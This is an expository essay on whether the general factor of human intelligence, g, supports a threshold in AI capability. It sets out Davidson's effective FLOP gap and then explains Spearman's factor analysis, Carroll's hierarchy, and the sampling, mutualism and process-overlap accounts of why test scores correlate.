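# Human psychometric g as an analogy for thresholds of machine general intelligence

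## The argument from human intelligence tests to a threshold in AI

People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as arithmetic or completing a pattern of shapes. Psychologists call this finding the positive manifold and summarise it with a single statistical dimension, the general factor of intelligence, or g. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) reason by analogy that if one capacity lies behind human skill at many different tasks, AI may have a similar capacity, and its competence at many tasks may rise together. There might even be a threshold of general ability above which a small further increase makes most remaining tasks doable.

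The analogy bears on how much AI must improve to go from doing 20 percent of human cognitive work to doing all of it. If it needs to improve only slightly, the first AI with a very large effect on the economy will arrive shortly before AI that can replace human thinking everywhere. Tom Davidson posed the question this way in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In the full text, the *Takeoff speeds report*, he argues that a short interval would leave people little time to experiment on systems that resemble dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. It would also make one company or state more likely to gain a decisive lead.

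### Effective compute and the effective FLOP gap

Davidson counts as a cognitive task any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does. Even a plumber's work includes some, such as looking at the leak and choosing a plan. He weights each task by the money people earned doing it in 2020, so "20 percent" means a fifth of the pay for cognitive work. AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from making the necessary changes to software and workflow and could finish them within a year. He concedes that 20 percent is a fairly arbitrary place to start. A single success such as automated driving might account for 5 percent, and by 50 percent AI might already have transformed the economy. At 20 percent, he estimates, AI could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output. A collection of narrow systems that together perform every task would also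 count as reaching 100 percent.

To say how far apart these two points lie, Davidson needs a scale of difficulty, and he uses the computation that goes into training. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, one elementary step of arithmetic. The largest training run he knew of in 2022 took about 3 × 10²⁴ of them. A raw count misses something, however, because better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for the quality of algorithms:

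effective compute = software quality × physical compute

If 2025 algorithms need a tenth of the computation that 2020 algorithms needed for the same result, one FLOP in 2025 counts as ten in 2020. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the same definition and calls the multiplier the "compute efficiency gain".

The multiplier can change with the size of the training run. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of an algorithm whose multiplier is two at 10¹⁵ FLOP and a thousand at 10²⁵ FLOP. No single number converts computation with such an algorithm into computation with older ones. Davidson measures computation in FLOP with 2020 algorithms, so his figures for very large future runs depend on how those algorithms would have performed at a scale that nobody tried.

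The effective FLOP gap is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than to train AI that can do 20 percent of them. Davidson's best guess is about 4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000. In his central scenario, AI reaches 20 percent at 10³² FLOP and 100 percent at 10³⁶. He considers anything from 1 order of magnitude (a factor of 10) to 8 (a factor of 100 million) plausible.

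Davidson reached the figure by weighing several weak considerations, two of which set an upper limit. If AI that does everything needs 10³⁶ FLOP and the largest run so far used 3 × 10²⁴, the gap cannot be much more than 11 orders of magnitude. He also judged that even a run about 300 times larger would fall short of 20 percent, which lowers the limit to 9.

Other evidence comes from how much tasks vary in difficulty for AI. The researcher Lukas Finnveden had extrapolated the benchmark scores of the GPT language models to larger sizes in a straight line, and the first benchmark passed 90 percent about 4 orders of magnitude before the last. Davidson subtracted one order of magnitude for more efficient training methods and added two because paid work is much more varied than benchmarks, for a total of 5. The gap could be wider if some jobs require training on tasks that take months, while tasks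 of a few seconds are enough for the first 20 percent.

By contrast, the difficulty of automating only part of a job suggests a small gap. A firm may find it impractical to hand over some steps of a workflow until AI can do nearly all of them, in which case the 20 percent mark comes late and the 100 percent mark follows soon after. A calculation from human brain size and IQ also suggests a small gap. Davidson's best guess depends on how much compute full automation is assumed to require. It falls to 2 or 3 orders of magnitude if 10³⁰ FLOP would be enough, and rises to 5 or 6 if it takes 10³⁸ or more.

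Dividing the gap by the growth rate of effective compute gives the time needed to cross it. At half an order of magnitude a year, a gap of 4 orders takes eight years. Davidson's fuller model, in which AI also speeds up research and economic growth, gave about five years on his best-guess inputs. When he varied the inputs at random, the median was about three years, with a tenth of the results below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5. These times go out of date more easily than the gap, because faster software progress shortens the crossing without changing the ratio between the two training requirements. Davidson assumed that software quality doubled about every two and a half years, whereas *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay on large language models, collects three estimates in which the computation needed for a given performance halves every six to eight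 months.

Davidson illustrates the gap with an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec described a "landscape of human competence", with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. The high ground represents abilities that people are strong at because they long mattered to human survival. Advancing computer performance is water slowly flooding the landscape. Moravec wrote that the flood had drowned the human calculators and record clerks half a century earlier, had now reached the foothills, and would cover the peaks within another half century at the present rate.

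In Davidson's version, the area of each patch of land is proportional to what people earned from that task in 2020. The effective FLOP gap is the extra training compute needed to raise the water from covering a fifth of the land to covering all of it. Tall, scattered mountains would make the gap wide. But if most of the dry land were a plateau, with tasks at nearly the same height, the water could stay just below the edge for a while and then cover almost everything after a slight rise. A threshold in AI would be the edge of such a plateau, and the analogy with g is one reason to expect one.

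### Correlation and variance

Variance measures how spread out a set of scores is. It is the average of the scores' squared distances from their mean. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1, the points on a graph of one score against the other fall exactly on a rising straight line. At 0, a straight line doesn't help predict one score from the other. Below 0, a high score on one test tends to go with a low score on the other.

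Suppose that five pupils score 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 in reading and, in the same order, 4, 2, 6, 10 and 8 in arithmetic. Both subjects have an average of 6 and a variance of 8. The better readers are mostly better at arithmetic, and the correlation is 0.8. A teacher who knew only the averages would guess 6 in arithmetic for every pupil, and the average squared error would be 8, the whole variance. If the teacher predicted arithmetic from reading with the best-fitting straight line, that error would fall to 2.88, which is 36 percent of 8. Reading therefore accounts for the other 64 percent of the variance in arithmetic, and this share, 0.64, is the square of the correlation.

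A correlation sounds larger than the share of variance it explains, which is its square. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) that verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, correlate at 0.72. One score therefore accounts for about 52 percent of the variance in the other, which leaves room for many good writers who are poor at mathematics. *General intelligence*, an article on the forum LessWrong, cites a correlation of 0.67 between pupils' French and English scores and takes it to mean that one predicts 67 percent of the variation in the other, but the correct figure is about 45 percent.

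### The five premises

The argument from g to a narrow gap has five premises:

1. Human scores on different mental tests correlate positively.
2. They do so because one underlying capacity affects performance on all the tests.
3. That capacity is what lets a human mind handle many kinds of task.
4. AI systems have a counterpart to this capacity, and the counterpart grows with training.
5. Once the counterpart reaches some level, most of the remaining tasks become doable within a small further increase.

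The conclusion is that the effective FLOP gap is narrow: one or two orders of magnitude, say, near the bottom of Davidson's range.

Premises 1 and 2 concern differences between people, premise 3 concerns the range of things one person can do, and premise 4 concerns machines. Only premise 5 concerns how many tasks a given improvement brings within reach. If 20 percent of tasks already lie at or near the level premise 5 describes, the conclusion follows from premise 5 alone, and the other four premises are reasons to believe premise 5.

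Few authors assert all five premises. The argument is reconstructed from pieces of reasoning that often appear in work with another purpose. For example, Alexander comes close to premises 1, 2 and 4 while defending intelligence as an ordinary, useful concept, but he does not claim that there is a threshold.

Premise 4 includes the seldom stated assumption that all intelligent beings, even of very different kinds, can be ranked at least roughly on a single scale from less to more intelligent. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call this the "linear model of intelligence" and try to refute it. As examples of the model, they quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote of a machine that reaches parity with a human baseline and later with humanity as a whole, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected narrow AI to keep becoming less narrow.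 They point out that talk of an intelligence explosion often relies on the same assumption, since a curve of intelligence against time needs a single quantity on its vertical axis.

Premise 3 and a mild form of premise 5 both appear in *General intelligence*. Humans are far better than chimpanzees at learning an enormous variety of things for which evolution gave them no instinct, from building dams to flying space probes. *General intelligence* explains this by a central capability that does work common to all these domains. The more central one takes this capability to be, the closer competence in one domain should be to competence in another. At one extreme, anything that can drive blue cars is a tiny step from driving red ones. At the other, a program can play noughts and crosses perfectly without being able to do anything else. The article nevertheless sets g aside as the wrong notion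 for AI, because g describes variation among humans and the capability in question is what separates humans from chimpanzees.

Davidson gives a more economic version of premise 5. He suggests that most high-level tasks may come within AI's reach almost together, either because the abilities they call for are alike or because the tasks have many steps in common. He treats this as one reason among several for a smaller gap, but his best guess for the gap is still 4 orders of magnitude.

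The online essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* makes the boldest statement of premise 5. It treats general intelligence as a binary property that a system either has or lacks, and claims that any system with it is capable of far more than any system without it. The essay models this on Turing-completeness in computer science. A set of rules for manipulating data is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation. Very simple rules can be enough, but a set that falls just short has limits that no amount of extra memory can remove. The essay allows for a delay between acquiring general intelligence and showing it, as when humans with brains of modern size hunted and gathered for thousands of years before building civilisations. It treats differences in g only as differences in how much computing power is available to each person's general component. On this account,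 every human is already past the threshold, and the case for premise 5 does not depend on premises 1 and 2.

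## How g is derived from test scores

More than a century of evidence supports Premise 1, that people's scores on different mental tests correlate positively. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman introduced the general factor in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, where he asked whether people with sharp senses are also the ones others judge intelligent.

### Spearman's schoolchildren

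Spearman tested the 24 oldest children of a village school in Berkshire, one at a time, in his own house. He looked for the smallest difference between two tones, two weights or two grey cards that each child could judge correctly about eight times in ten. He compared the results with rankings of the children's cleverness at school and of their common sense outside it. At a preparatory school for boys he gave 33 pupils the pitch test and compared it with their examination ranks, which he adjusted for age, and with a ranking of their musical ability. These are the correlations he reported from the boys' school:

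| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All 15 correlations are positive. They also form what Spearman called a hierarchy, falling or staying level from left to right and from top to bottom, except that mathematics correlates a little more with music than with pitch. One shared factor would produce this pattern, because the more a subject depended on it, the more that subject would correlate with the others.

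Spearman's other argument concerned measurement error, which makes correlations look smaller than they are. To correct for it, he divided the correlation between two measures by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. A measure's reliability is its correlation with a repetition of itself. He checked the method by having a man and a woman each shoot repeatedly at the same series of numbered bands. Their hits correlated with each other's at 0.52, while the man's rounds correlated with one another at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36. Dividing 0.52 by the square root of 0.74 × 0.36 gives about 1, as expected for two people aiming at the same targets.

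In the village, the rankings of intelligence correlated with the sensory tests at 0.38 on average. The rankings correlated with each other at 0.55, and the sensory tests correlated with each other at 0.25. The same formula corrects the 0.38 to about 1. Spearman inferred that what the three senses have in common is also what the rankings have in common, and that all intellectual activities share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)".

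His data were too limited to support so exact a result. If the sensory tests had correlated with each other at 0.40 instead of 0.25, the corrected figure would have been 0.81. The pitch figures in the table come from only the 22 boys who took music lessons, and in a sample that small, a correlation of 0.66 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.33 to 0.85.

The positive correlations have held up much better. In *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations*, Warne and Burningham (2019) gathered 97 sets of test scores from 52,340 people. Factor analysis produced a single factor in 71 of the sets. In 23 of the other 26, it produced several factors, and analyzing those in turn produced a single higher-level factor. Premise 1 is about as secure as any finding in psychology, at least for the kinds of test that psychologists give.

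### The one-factor model

Spearman's explanation amounts to a simple equation for each test:

score = loading × g + a part specific to the test

Test scores and g are scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A test's loading is its correlation with g. The specific part of a score covers measurement error and skills that only that test calls for. The model assumes that this part is uncorrelated with g and with the specific part of any other test.

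On this scale, the correlation between two tests is the average, across everyone tested, of the product of their two scores. Multiplying the two equations together gives four terms. Three of them contain a specific part and average to zero. The fourth is the first loading × the second loading × g². Since g² averages 1, the correlation is the product of the two loadings.

Suppose that four tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The model then predicts these correlations:

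| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 2 | 0.56 | | |
| Test 3 | 0.48 | 0.42 | |
| Test 4 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

A psychologist starts with the correlations and works backwards to the loadings. To find the loading of test 1, the psychologist multiplies its correlations with tests 2 and 3, divides by the correlation between those two, and takes the square root. Here 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. Real scores never fit perfectly, so different trios of tests give slightly different answers. Factor analysis is a family of methods for finding the loadings that come closest to reproducing all the correlations together.

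The model can also fail. Writing r₁₂ for the correlation between tests 1 and 2, Spearman's later work used a quantity called the tetrad difference:

r₁₂ × r₃₄ − r₁₃ × r₂₄

In the example, the tetrad difference is 0.56 × 0.30 − 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168 − 0.168 = 0. It must be zero because each product contains all four loadings once. Positive correlations alone don't guarantee this, so it tests whether one factor is enough. For classics, French, English and mathematics in Spearman's table, the difference is 0.83 × 0.64 − 0.78 × 0.67, or about 0.01. Pairing the same subjects differently gives 0.83 × 0.64 − 0.70 × 0.67, or about 0.06. One factor therefore fits his school subjects well, but not perfectly.

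The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance that g accounts for. In the example, the squares are 0.64, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.25. Their average is 0.435, so g accounts for 43.5 percent of the variance and the specific parts account for the other 56.5 percent. The usual figure for human tests is 40 to 50 percent, though it appears to be lower among people of high ability. The first factor averaged 45.9 percent in Warne and Burningham's collection. *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition* reports 38.9 percent for four short tests that 76,783 British volunteers took.

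The method of calculation affects these percentages. Many researchers use the first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, as a stand-in for g. *The dependability of the general factor of intelligence* (Major, 2010) cites a survey in which 27 of 55 exploratory analyses did so, and argues against the practice. A principal component doesn't separate the variance that the tests share from the variance specific to each test, so it overstates the general factor. In the four-test example, the first principal component accounts for about 57 percent of the variance, while g accounts for 43.5 percent. Even if the four tests were uncorrelated, the first component would account for 25 percent.

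### Thurstone's objection and Carroll's hierarchy

If tests 1 and 2 in the example were both vocabulary tests, people who read a lot would do well on both for reasons that have little to do with tests 3 and 4. The correlation between tests 1 and 2 might then be 0.70 instead of 0.56, and the tetrad difference would be 0.70 × 0.30 − 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.042. No four loadings on a single factor can reproduce these correlations.

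Spearman had already found an example of this in 1904. Two Latin exercises had something in common that two French exercises lacked, and even after correction the Latin pair and the French pair correlated at only 0.86. He considered such overlaps a minor complication that arises when tests are very alike. As psychologists collected larger sets of tests, they found that such overlaps were widespread. In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed explaining the correlations without g, using seven "primary mental abilities", including verbal comprehension, facility with numbers and spatial visualisation.

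Thurstone's early analyses treated these abilities as uncorrelated. When he later allowed them to correlate, they did so positively, just as the tests had. A second factor analysis, this time of the correlations between abilities, can therefore find a general factor above them. Thurstone was still right that one factor can't explain the correlations between tests.

The American psychologist John Carroll gave this compromise its standard form in 1993. *Are the General Factors From Different Child And Adolescent Intelligence Tests the Same?* (Floyd, Reynolds and colleagues, 2013) describes how he reanalysed more than 460 data sets and arrived at three levels. Narrow abilities, such as memory span, are at the bottom, broad abilities are above them, and g is at the top. *Giftedness*, a review of theories of high ability, lists more than 70 narrow abilities and eight broad ones, which include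 fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems), crystallised intelligence (using acquired knowledge), visual perception, and memory and learning.

In such a hierarchy, g affects test scores through broad abilities. If a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.9 on verbal ability, and verbal ability has a loading of 0.8 on g, the test's loading on g is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Two vocabulary tests can correlate more strongly than their g loadings alone would predict, because they also share the part of verbal ability that is independent of g.

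Carroll's hierarchy describes the correlations but does not settle what causes them. Godfrey Thomson had replied to Spearman early on that many separate capacities could produce the same pattern. Carroll thought g might reflect something in the brain, but *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (McGrew, 2023) quotes him as leaving open whether it was "merely a mathematical artifact". The psychologist John Horn, whose list of broad abilities was close to Carroll's, rejected g altogether.

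### Whether different batteries yield the same g

If the general factor changed whenever someone swapped one battery (a set of tests given together) for another, it would reflect the choice of tests more than the people who took them. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) examined this in *Just one g* with 436 adults, most of them twins who had grown up apart or the twins' relatives and spouses. Over a week of assessments, the participants took 42 tests from three batteries, which different psychologists had designed with different ideas of what intelligence includes. One emphasised inductive reasoning and verbal knowledge, another emphasised non-verbal reasoning and visualising patterns, and the third, the widely used Wechsler scale, was more evenly balanced.

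Johnson and colleagues fitted a separate hierarchy to each battery and then estimated the correlations among the three general factors at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. These correlations are between underlying factors, excluding measurement error and everything specific to particular tests, so two actual IQ scores for the same person agree less closely.

A second study, *Still just 1 g* (Johnson, te Nijenhuis and Bouchard, 2008), analysed five test batteries taken by a very different group, 500 Dutch seamen who were close in age and somewhat restricted in their range of ability. Many of the tests measured perception and manual dexterity, and few were verbal. The correlations between the batteries' general factors were all at least 0.95, except those involving the Cattell Culture Fair Test, where the lowest was 0.77. That battery has only four tasks, all of which involve completing a pattern in much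 the same way.

Among children, the agreement was strong but less uniform. Floyd and colleagues analysed five samples of between 83 and 200 children who had taken at least two of six intelligence tests. They had predicted that every correlation between general factors would exceed 0.95. Three did, and the other two were 0.89 and 0.92.

Broad batteries therefore yield very nearly the same g, though narrow ones may not. The psychologist Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of g, accepted that the factor always depends to some extent on the number and variety of the tests. The studies also suggest that the tests measure more than g. In the 2004 data, a model with g but no broad abilities fitted markedly worse than one with both, and Johnson and colleagues warned against treating what g leaves out as "noise", since much of it recurred from one battery to another. They estimated that g accounts for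 perhaps half of the variability. Its share of the variability in the 42 individual tests was lower, at an average of 38 percent, which is the mean of the squared loadings. The loadings range from 0.31, for tracing a path through a grid of dots, to 0.85, for working out relationships in a family tree.

### What an IQ score means

An IQ score shows how a person's overall result on a test battery compares with the results of other people the same age. Test publishers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so someone with an IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above average and has done better than about 98 percent of people their age.

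The total score on several tests reflects g much more than any single test does, because g raises or lowers all the scores together, while the specific parts partly cancel. In the four-test example, the loadings add up to 2.6, so g contributes 2.6², or 6.76, to the variance of the total. The specific parts contribute 2.26. The share due to g is therefore 6.76 out of 9.02, or 75 percent, compared with 43.5 percent for the average single test. *How well is psychometric g indexed by global composites?* (Reynolds, Floyd and Niileksela, 2013) found that g explained 82 to 83 percent of the variance in overall scores on three popular intelligence tests. IQ can therefore be a good measure of g even if g is only a modest guide to how well someone will do on a particular task.

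An IQ score shows how far a person is from the average of a comparison group, in units of how much people in that group differ. The scale has no natural zero, so an IQ of 140 isn't twice an IQ of 70. Average test performance rose over the generations, a trend known as the Flynn effect, so publishers have to update their norms. The participants in the 2004 study had an average Wechsler IQ of 118.5, but this may be inflated, because the norms dated from 1955 and the testing began in 1979. *To g or Not to g?* reports that the gains across generations tended to be larger in fluid than in crystallised intelligence, and that some researchers deny that general intelligence rose at all.

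The correlations behind g also contain no information about how hard the tests are. In the earlier example, the five pupils' reading and arithmetic scores had a correlation of 0.8. If their teacher set an easier arithmetic paper and each pupil scored 50 points more, the correlation would still be 0.8. The same table of correlations could come from people who solve nearly every problem or from people who solve hardly any.

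### Which abilities the tests leave out

Researchers can find positive correlations only among the abilities they test. *Brain maps of general cognitive functioning*, a 2025 study, estimated g in three large groups of British adults from 10, 5 and 13 tests, which covered verbal ability, reasoning, processing speed and aspects of memory. To save time, Johnson and colleagues left out tests of originality, representational drawing, auditory ability and social perception, among others, and dropped a test of aesthetic judgement because they didn't consider it relevant to cognitive ability. McGrew describes proposals to add emotional and social intelligence to Carroll's scheme and to treat finding one's way over large distances as a separate part of spatial ability.

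Another limit is that Carroll's data sets, published between 1925 and 1987, came mostly from North America and Europe, as *Towards a Model of Valued Human Cognitive Abilities* points out. Warne and Burningham's collection fills much of that gap. However, The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, cautioned that finding a general factor in each data set does not mean it is the same factor in all of them. Showing that it is the same would require people who had taken several test batteries, as the Dutch seamen had.

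The brevity of the tests may matter more for a comparison with paid work. Most tests in two of the three batteries from 2004 took three to ten minutes each. Scores on g help predict success at work, as Floyd and colleagues note, so what the tests measure carries over to longer tasks to some degree. But a correlation between g and overall job success doesn't show how skill at negotiating a contract correlates with skill at debugging a program or managing a six-month project.

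## Why test scores correlate: one capacity or many

Factor analysis cannot establish premise 2, that one underlying capacity makes people's test scores correlate. It finds the same loadings whatever produced the correlations.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates psychometric g, the statistical dimension, from psychological g, a real capacity that would explain why tests correlate. The disagreement is about psychological g. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* contrasts the usual interpretation, that g causes test performance, with the possibility that g is a consequence of it. A price index is a consequence in this sense, since it summarises thousands of prices without causing them.

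### A single cause

Spearman came to think of g as a mental energy that supplies the whole brain, with each specific ability as an engine that runs on it. Later psychologists looked for a cause they could measure. Arthur Jensen favoured the speed or efficiency with which the nervous system processes information. If short-term memory fades within seconds, someone who works faster can complete more steps of a problem before it fades, whether the problem involves words, numbers or shapes. Other candidates include working memory capacity, brain size and how easily the brain's connections change.

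Results from tasks that need almost no knowledge or strategy support the single-cause view. The psychologist Hans Eysenck (1987) drew on studies of reaction times and of the brain's electrical responses to stimuli, which researchers had begun to use as measures of intelligence. Pressing a button quickly and defining words seem to have no skill in common, but a faster or more efficient brain might help with both. The view also needs few assumptions and easily explains why different test batteries yield nearly the same g.

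If g is one quantity, some measurement ought to correlate with it almost perfectly, but nobody has found one. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) reviewed the search. Reaction time, the speed of nerve signals and the brain's use of glucose had all produced interesting correlations, but psychologists had not generally accepted any of them as the cause. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) cites a correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and intelligence among adults, which means that brain size accounts for only about 16 percent of the variance. The right quantity may be one that nobody has thought to measure, but that explanation is less convincing after a century of searching.

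### Thomson's sampling model

Godfrey Thomson developed his reply to Spearman from 1916 onwards, starting with dice experiments. In his eventual model, the mind contains a very large number of independent elements, which he called bonds, and each test draws on a random share of them. He deliberately left open what the bonds were. Some might be inherited and others habits or pieces of knowledge.

Suppose that there are N elements. People differ in how good each one is, with a variance of 1, and a person who is good on one element is no likelier to be good on another. A test score is the sum of the elements that the test uses. If test 1 uses a share p₁ of the elements, its variance is p₁N, and the variance of test 2 is p₂N. On average the two tests have p₁p₂N elements in common. Only those shared elements make the scores rise and fall together, so their number is the covariance, the average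 product of the two scores when each is measured from its mean. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives the correlation:

correlation = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂)

The number of elements cancels out. With 1,000 elements and four tests that use shares of 0.64, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.25, the results are:

| Pair of tests | Elements each uses | Elements in common, on average | Correlation |
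|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 640 and 490 | 313.6 | 0.56 |
| 1 and 3 | 640 and 360 | 230.4 | 0.48 |
| 1 and 4 | 640 and 250 | 160 | 0.40 |
| 2 and 3 | 490 and 360 | 176.4 | 0.42 |
| 2 and 4 | 490 and 250 | 122.5 | 0.35 |
| 3 and 4 | 360 and 250 | 90 | 0.30 |

These are the same six correlations that a single factor produced in the earlier four-test example, with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The tetrad differences are again zero, so we cannot tell from the correlations whether there is one cause or a thousand.

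The model also gives g a different meaning, as the overall quality of a person's elements. If someone could add up all 1,000 elements in each person's mind, the total would correlate with test 1 at √0.64, or 0.8, which is the test's loading on g. Two people with the same total might have few strengths in common.

*A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) brought the model back into discussion after decades of neglect. *Measuring mental capacity*, a later paper that builds on this work, describes Spearman's and Thomson's models as statistically indistinguishable but radically different as accounts of the brain. A statistician's online notebook, *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), suggests looking beyond correlations. If one factor explained everything except random noise, people's expected scores on four tests would all lie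 on a single line in a four-dimensional graph, whereas Thomson's model has no such restriction. This check would be hard to apply because Spearman also allowed for lasting skills specific to each test, which would move people's scores off the line.

Tests do overlap, which counts in Thomson's favour. A word problem in arithmetic requires reading, and a reading test requires memory. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, doubt that anyone can build a test that measures strictly one thing. They add that in Thomson's model the positive correlations would disappear if psychologists could build such tests, which makes the positive manifold a product of imperfect measurement.

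Van der Maas and colleagues summarise several objections raised by Jensen and Eysenck. If a high loading means a test uses a large share of the mind, very narrow tests shouldn't have high loadings, but some do. Tests that look alike should correlate strongly, yet repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards, while some tests that seem to have nothing in common correlate highly. And if every test draws on elements from all over the mind, brain damage should impair performance generally, but it sometimes impairs one ability and spares the rest.

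Tredoux objects that Thomson's model still contains g. He argues that an element that can contribute to any test is already a small piece of general ability, and that the share of elements a test uses is the same thing as its g loading. He adds that hard problems often consist of steps that depend on one another. Using more elements doesn't solve such a problem unless something organises the work, and the model has nothing that does so.

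The objection about renaming is algebraically correct, but it doesn't fix the problem with premise 2. Improving a single common cause raises every score, whereas improving one of a thousand independent elements barely changes any score. With independent elements, a large general improvement therefore requires hundreds of separate improvements.

### Mutualism

Thomson's elements stay independent throughout life. Van der Maas and colleagues proposed instead that abilities start out independent and become correlated because they help one another grow. They compare the mind to a lake. Lakes with clear water may also have more kinds of fish and more plants, so a factor analysis of many lakes might produce a general factor of lake quality. Biologists wouldn't need to look for a substance behind that factor, because the correlations would arise from the parts of a lake affecting one another.

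In children, a better short-term memory makes it easier to develop good strategies, and good strategies make more efficient use of short-term memory. Knowing some grammar helps a child work out what new words mean, and knowing words helps with grammar. The model describes this with an equation for the growth of each ability:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of ability i, and dxᵢ/dt is its growth rate, which depends partly on aᵢ. Kᵢ is the ceiling the ability would reach without help from other abilities, which van der Maas and colleagues attribute mainly to biological limits. The first term describes ordinary growth, which slows as the ability nears its ceiling. The second term adds up the help from all the other abilities, where Mᵢⱼ is how strongly ability j helps ability i. Kᵢ varies between people, but Mᵢⱼ is the same for everyone.

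Growth stops when the two terms cancel. Each ability has then reached its own ceiling plus the help it receives:

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

In matrix notation, the final levels are x = (I − M)⁻¹K, where I is the identity matrix. With just two abilities that help each other with strength m, the solution is:

x₁ = (K₁ + mK₂) / (1 − m²)

x₂ = (K₂ + mK₁) / (1 − m²)

Each ability now depends on both ceilings. If the ceilings are uncorrelated and equally variable, the correlation between the abilities is 2m/(1 + m²), or 0.55 when m is 0.3. With the same m, someone whose ceilings are both 10 has abilities that both settle at about 14.3. If the first ceiling were 12 instead, the first ability would be 2.2 points higher and the second 0.66 points higher, even though the second ceiling was still 10.

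Many weak links between abilities can have the same effect as one strong link. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities, uncorrelated ceilings and links that all had a strength of 0.05. The final scores correlated at close to 0.5, and a single factor fitted them well. When the links were stronger within four groups of abilities (0.08) than between groups (0.02), the analysis produced four broad factors with a general factor above them, much like Carroll's hierarchy. The correlations can stay positive when some links are harmful, as when time spent on chess leaves less for anything else.

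The model explains some facts that the single-cause view has trouble explaining. A 1949 study found essentially no correlation between test performance in the first three years of life and at 18. In the model, early scores depend on starting levels and growth speeds, but final scores depend on the ceilings and the links, so early scores predict little about final ones. Selective brain damage is also less of a problem for this model than it was for Thomson's theory. Short-term memory may be essential while someone learns a skill and unnecessary once the skill is automatic. Short-term memory and the skill would then correlate across people, even though an adult could lose one and keep the other.

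With 16 abilities, however, there are 240 possible links, and a model with so many adjustable numbers can fit almost any data. Van der Maas and colleagues reply that theory and experiments can fix many of these numbers. They also say that two findings would count against their model: a variable that correlates perfectly with g, or a strong general factor in infancy, before the abilities have had time to strengthen one another. The strongest version of mutualism also implies that g should account for more of the variance as children develop. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues, 2017) reviews studies that found no clear increase, including one that found a fairly stable structure from the age of two and a half to ten.

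### Shared bottlenecks and networks of knowledge

In 2016 the psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway revised Thomson's model to produce process overlap theory, in which tests sample some mental processes more often than others. Each test needs specialised processes, such as verbal or spatial ones, and some of a limited set of executive processes, which control attention and keep track of goals and intermediate results. Executive processes are useful in almost any demanding test, so different tests share them far more often than they share specialised ones.

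Executive processes also act as bottlenecks. In Thomson's model, the score is a sum, so strength in one element makes up for weakness in another. Process overlap theory instead multiplies the probabilities that each kind of process is good enough for the problem. Suppose a person's executive processes are good enough for problems of a certain difficulty half the time, and their verbal skills nine times in ten. Their chance of solving a verbal problem is then 0.5 × 0.9, or 45 percent, and perfect verbal skills would raise it only to 50 percent. The same limit applies to spatial and numerical problems, so the person does poorly on all of them, and scores correlate even if the specialised skills are independent. This may also explain why g seems to account for more of the variance among people of lower ability, since they run into the executive limit more often.

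*Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* tested the theory directly by measuring selective attention, sustained attention and the speed of simple decisions. These measures accounted for part of what all the intelligence tests had in common. If different tests shared different executive processes, as the theory holds, each measure should also have accounted for correlations between particular tests, but none did. This result fits a single general factor at least as well as it fits the theory, although other executive processes might behave differently.

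A 2019 theory by Alexander Savi and colleagues treats a person's intelligence as a growing network of facts and procedures rather than a set of abilities. New items attach to ones already learned, so someone who knows how to multiply is more likely to learn how to find an area. Dense connections within a subject produce broad abilities, and sparser connections between subjects produce a general factor. Each person has a different network, so two people with the same IQ may know very different things. Krakauer cites Savi and colleagues' view that psychometric g is an index that summarises the system without causing it. The theory covers both learning and intelligence, but testing it would require tracing how thousands of items connect in one person's mind, and a test battery samples only a tiny part of such a network.

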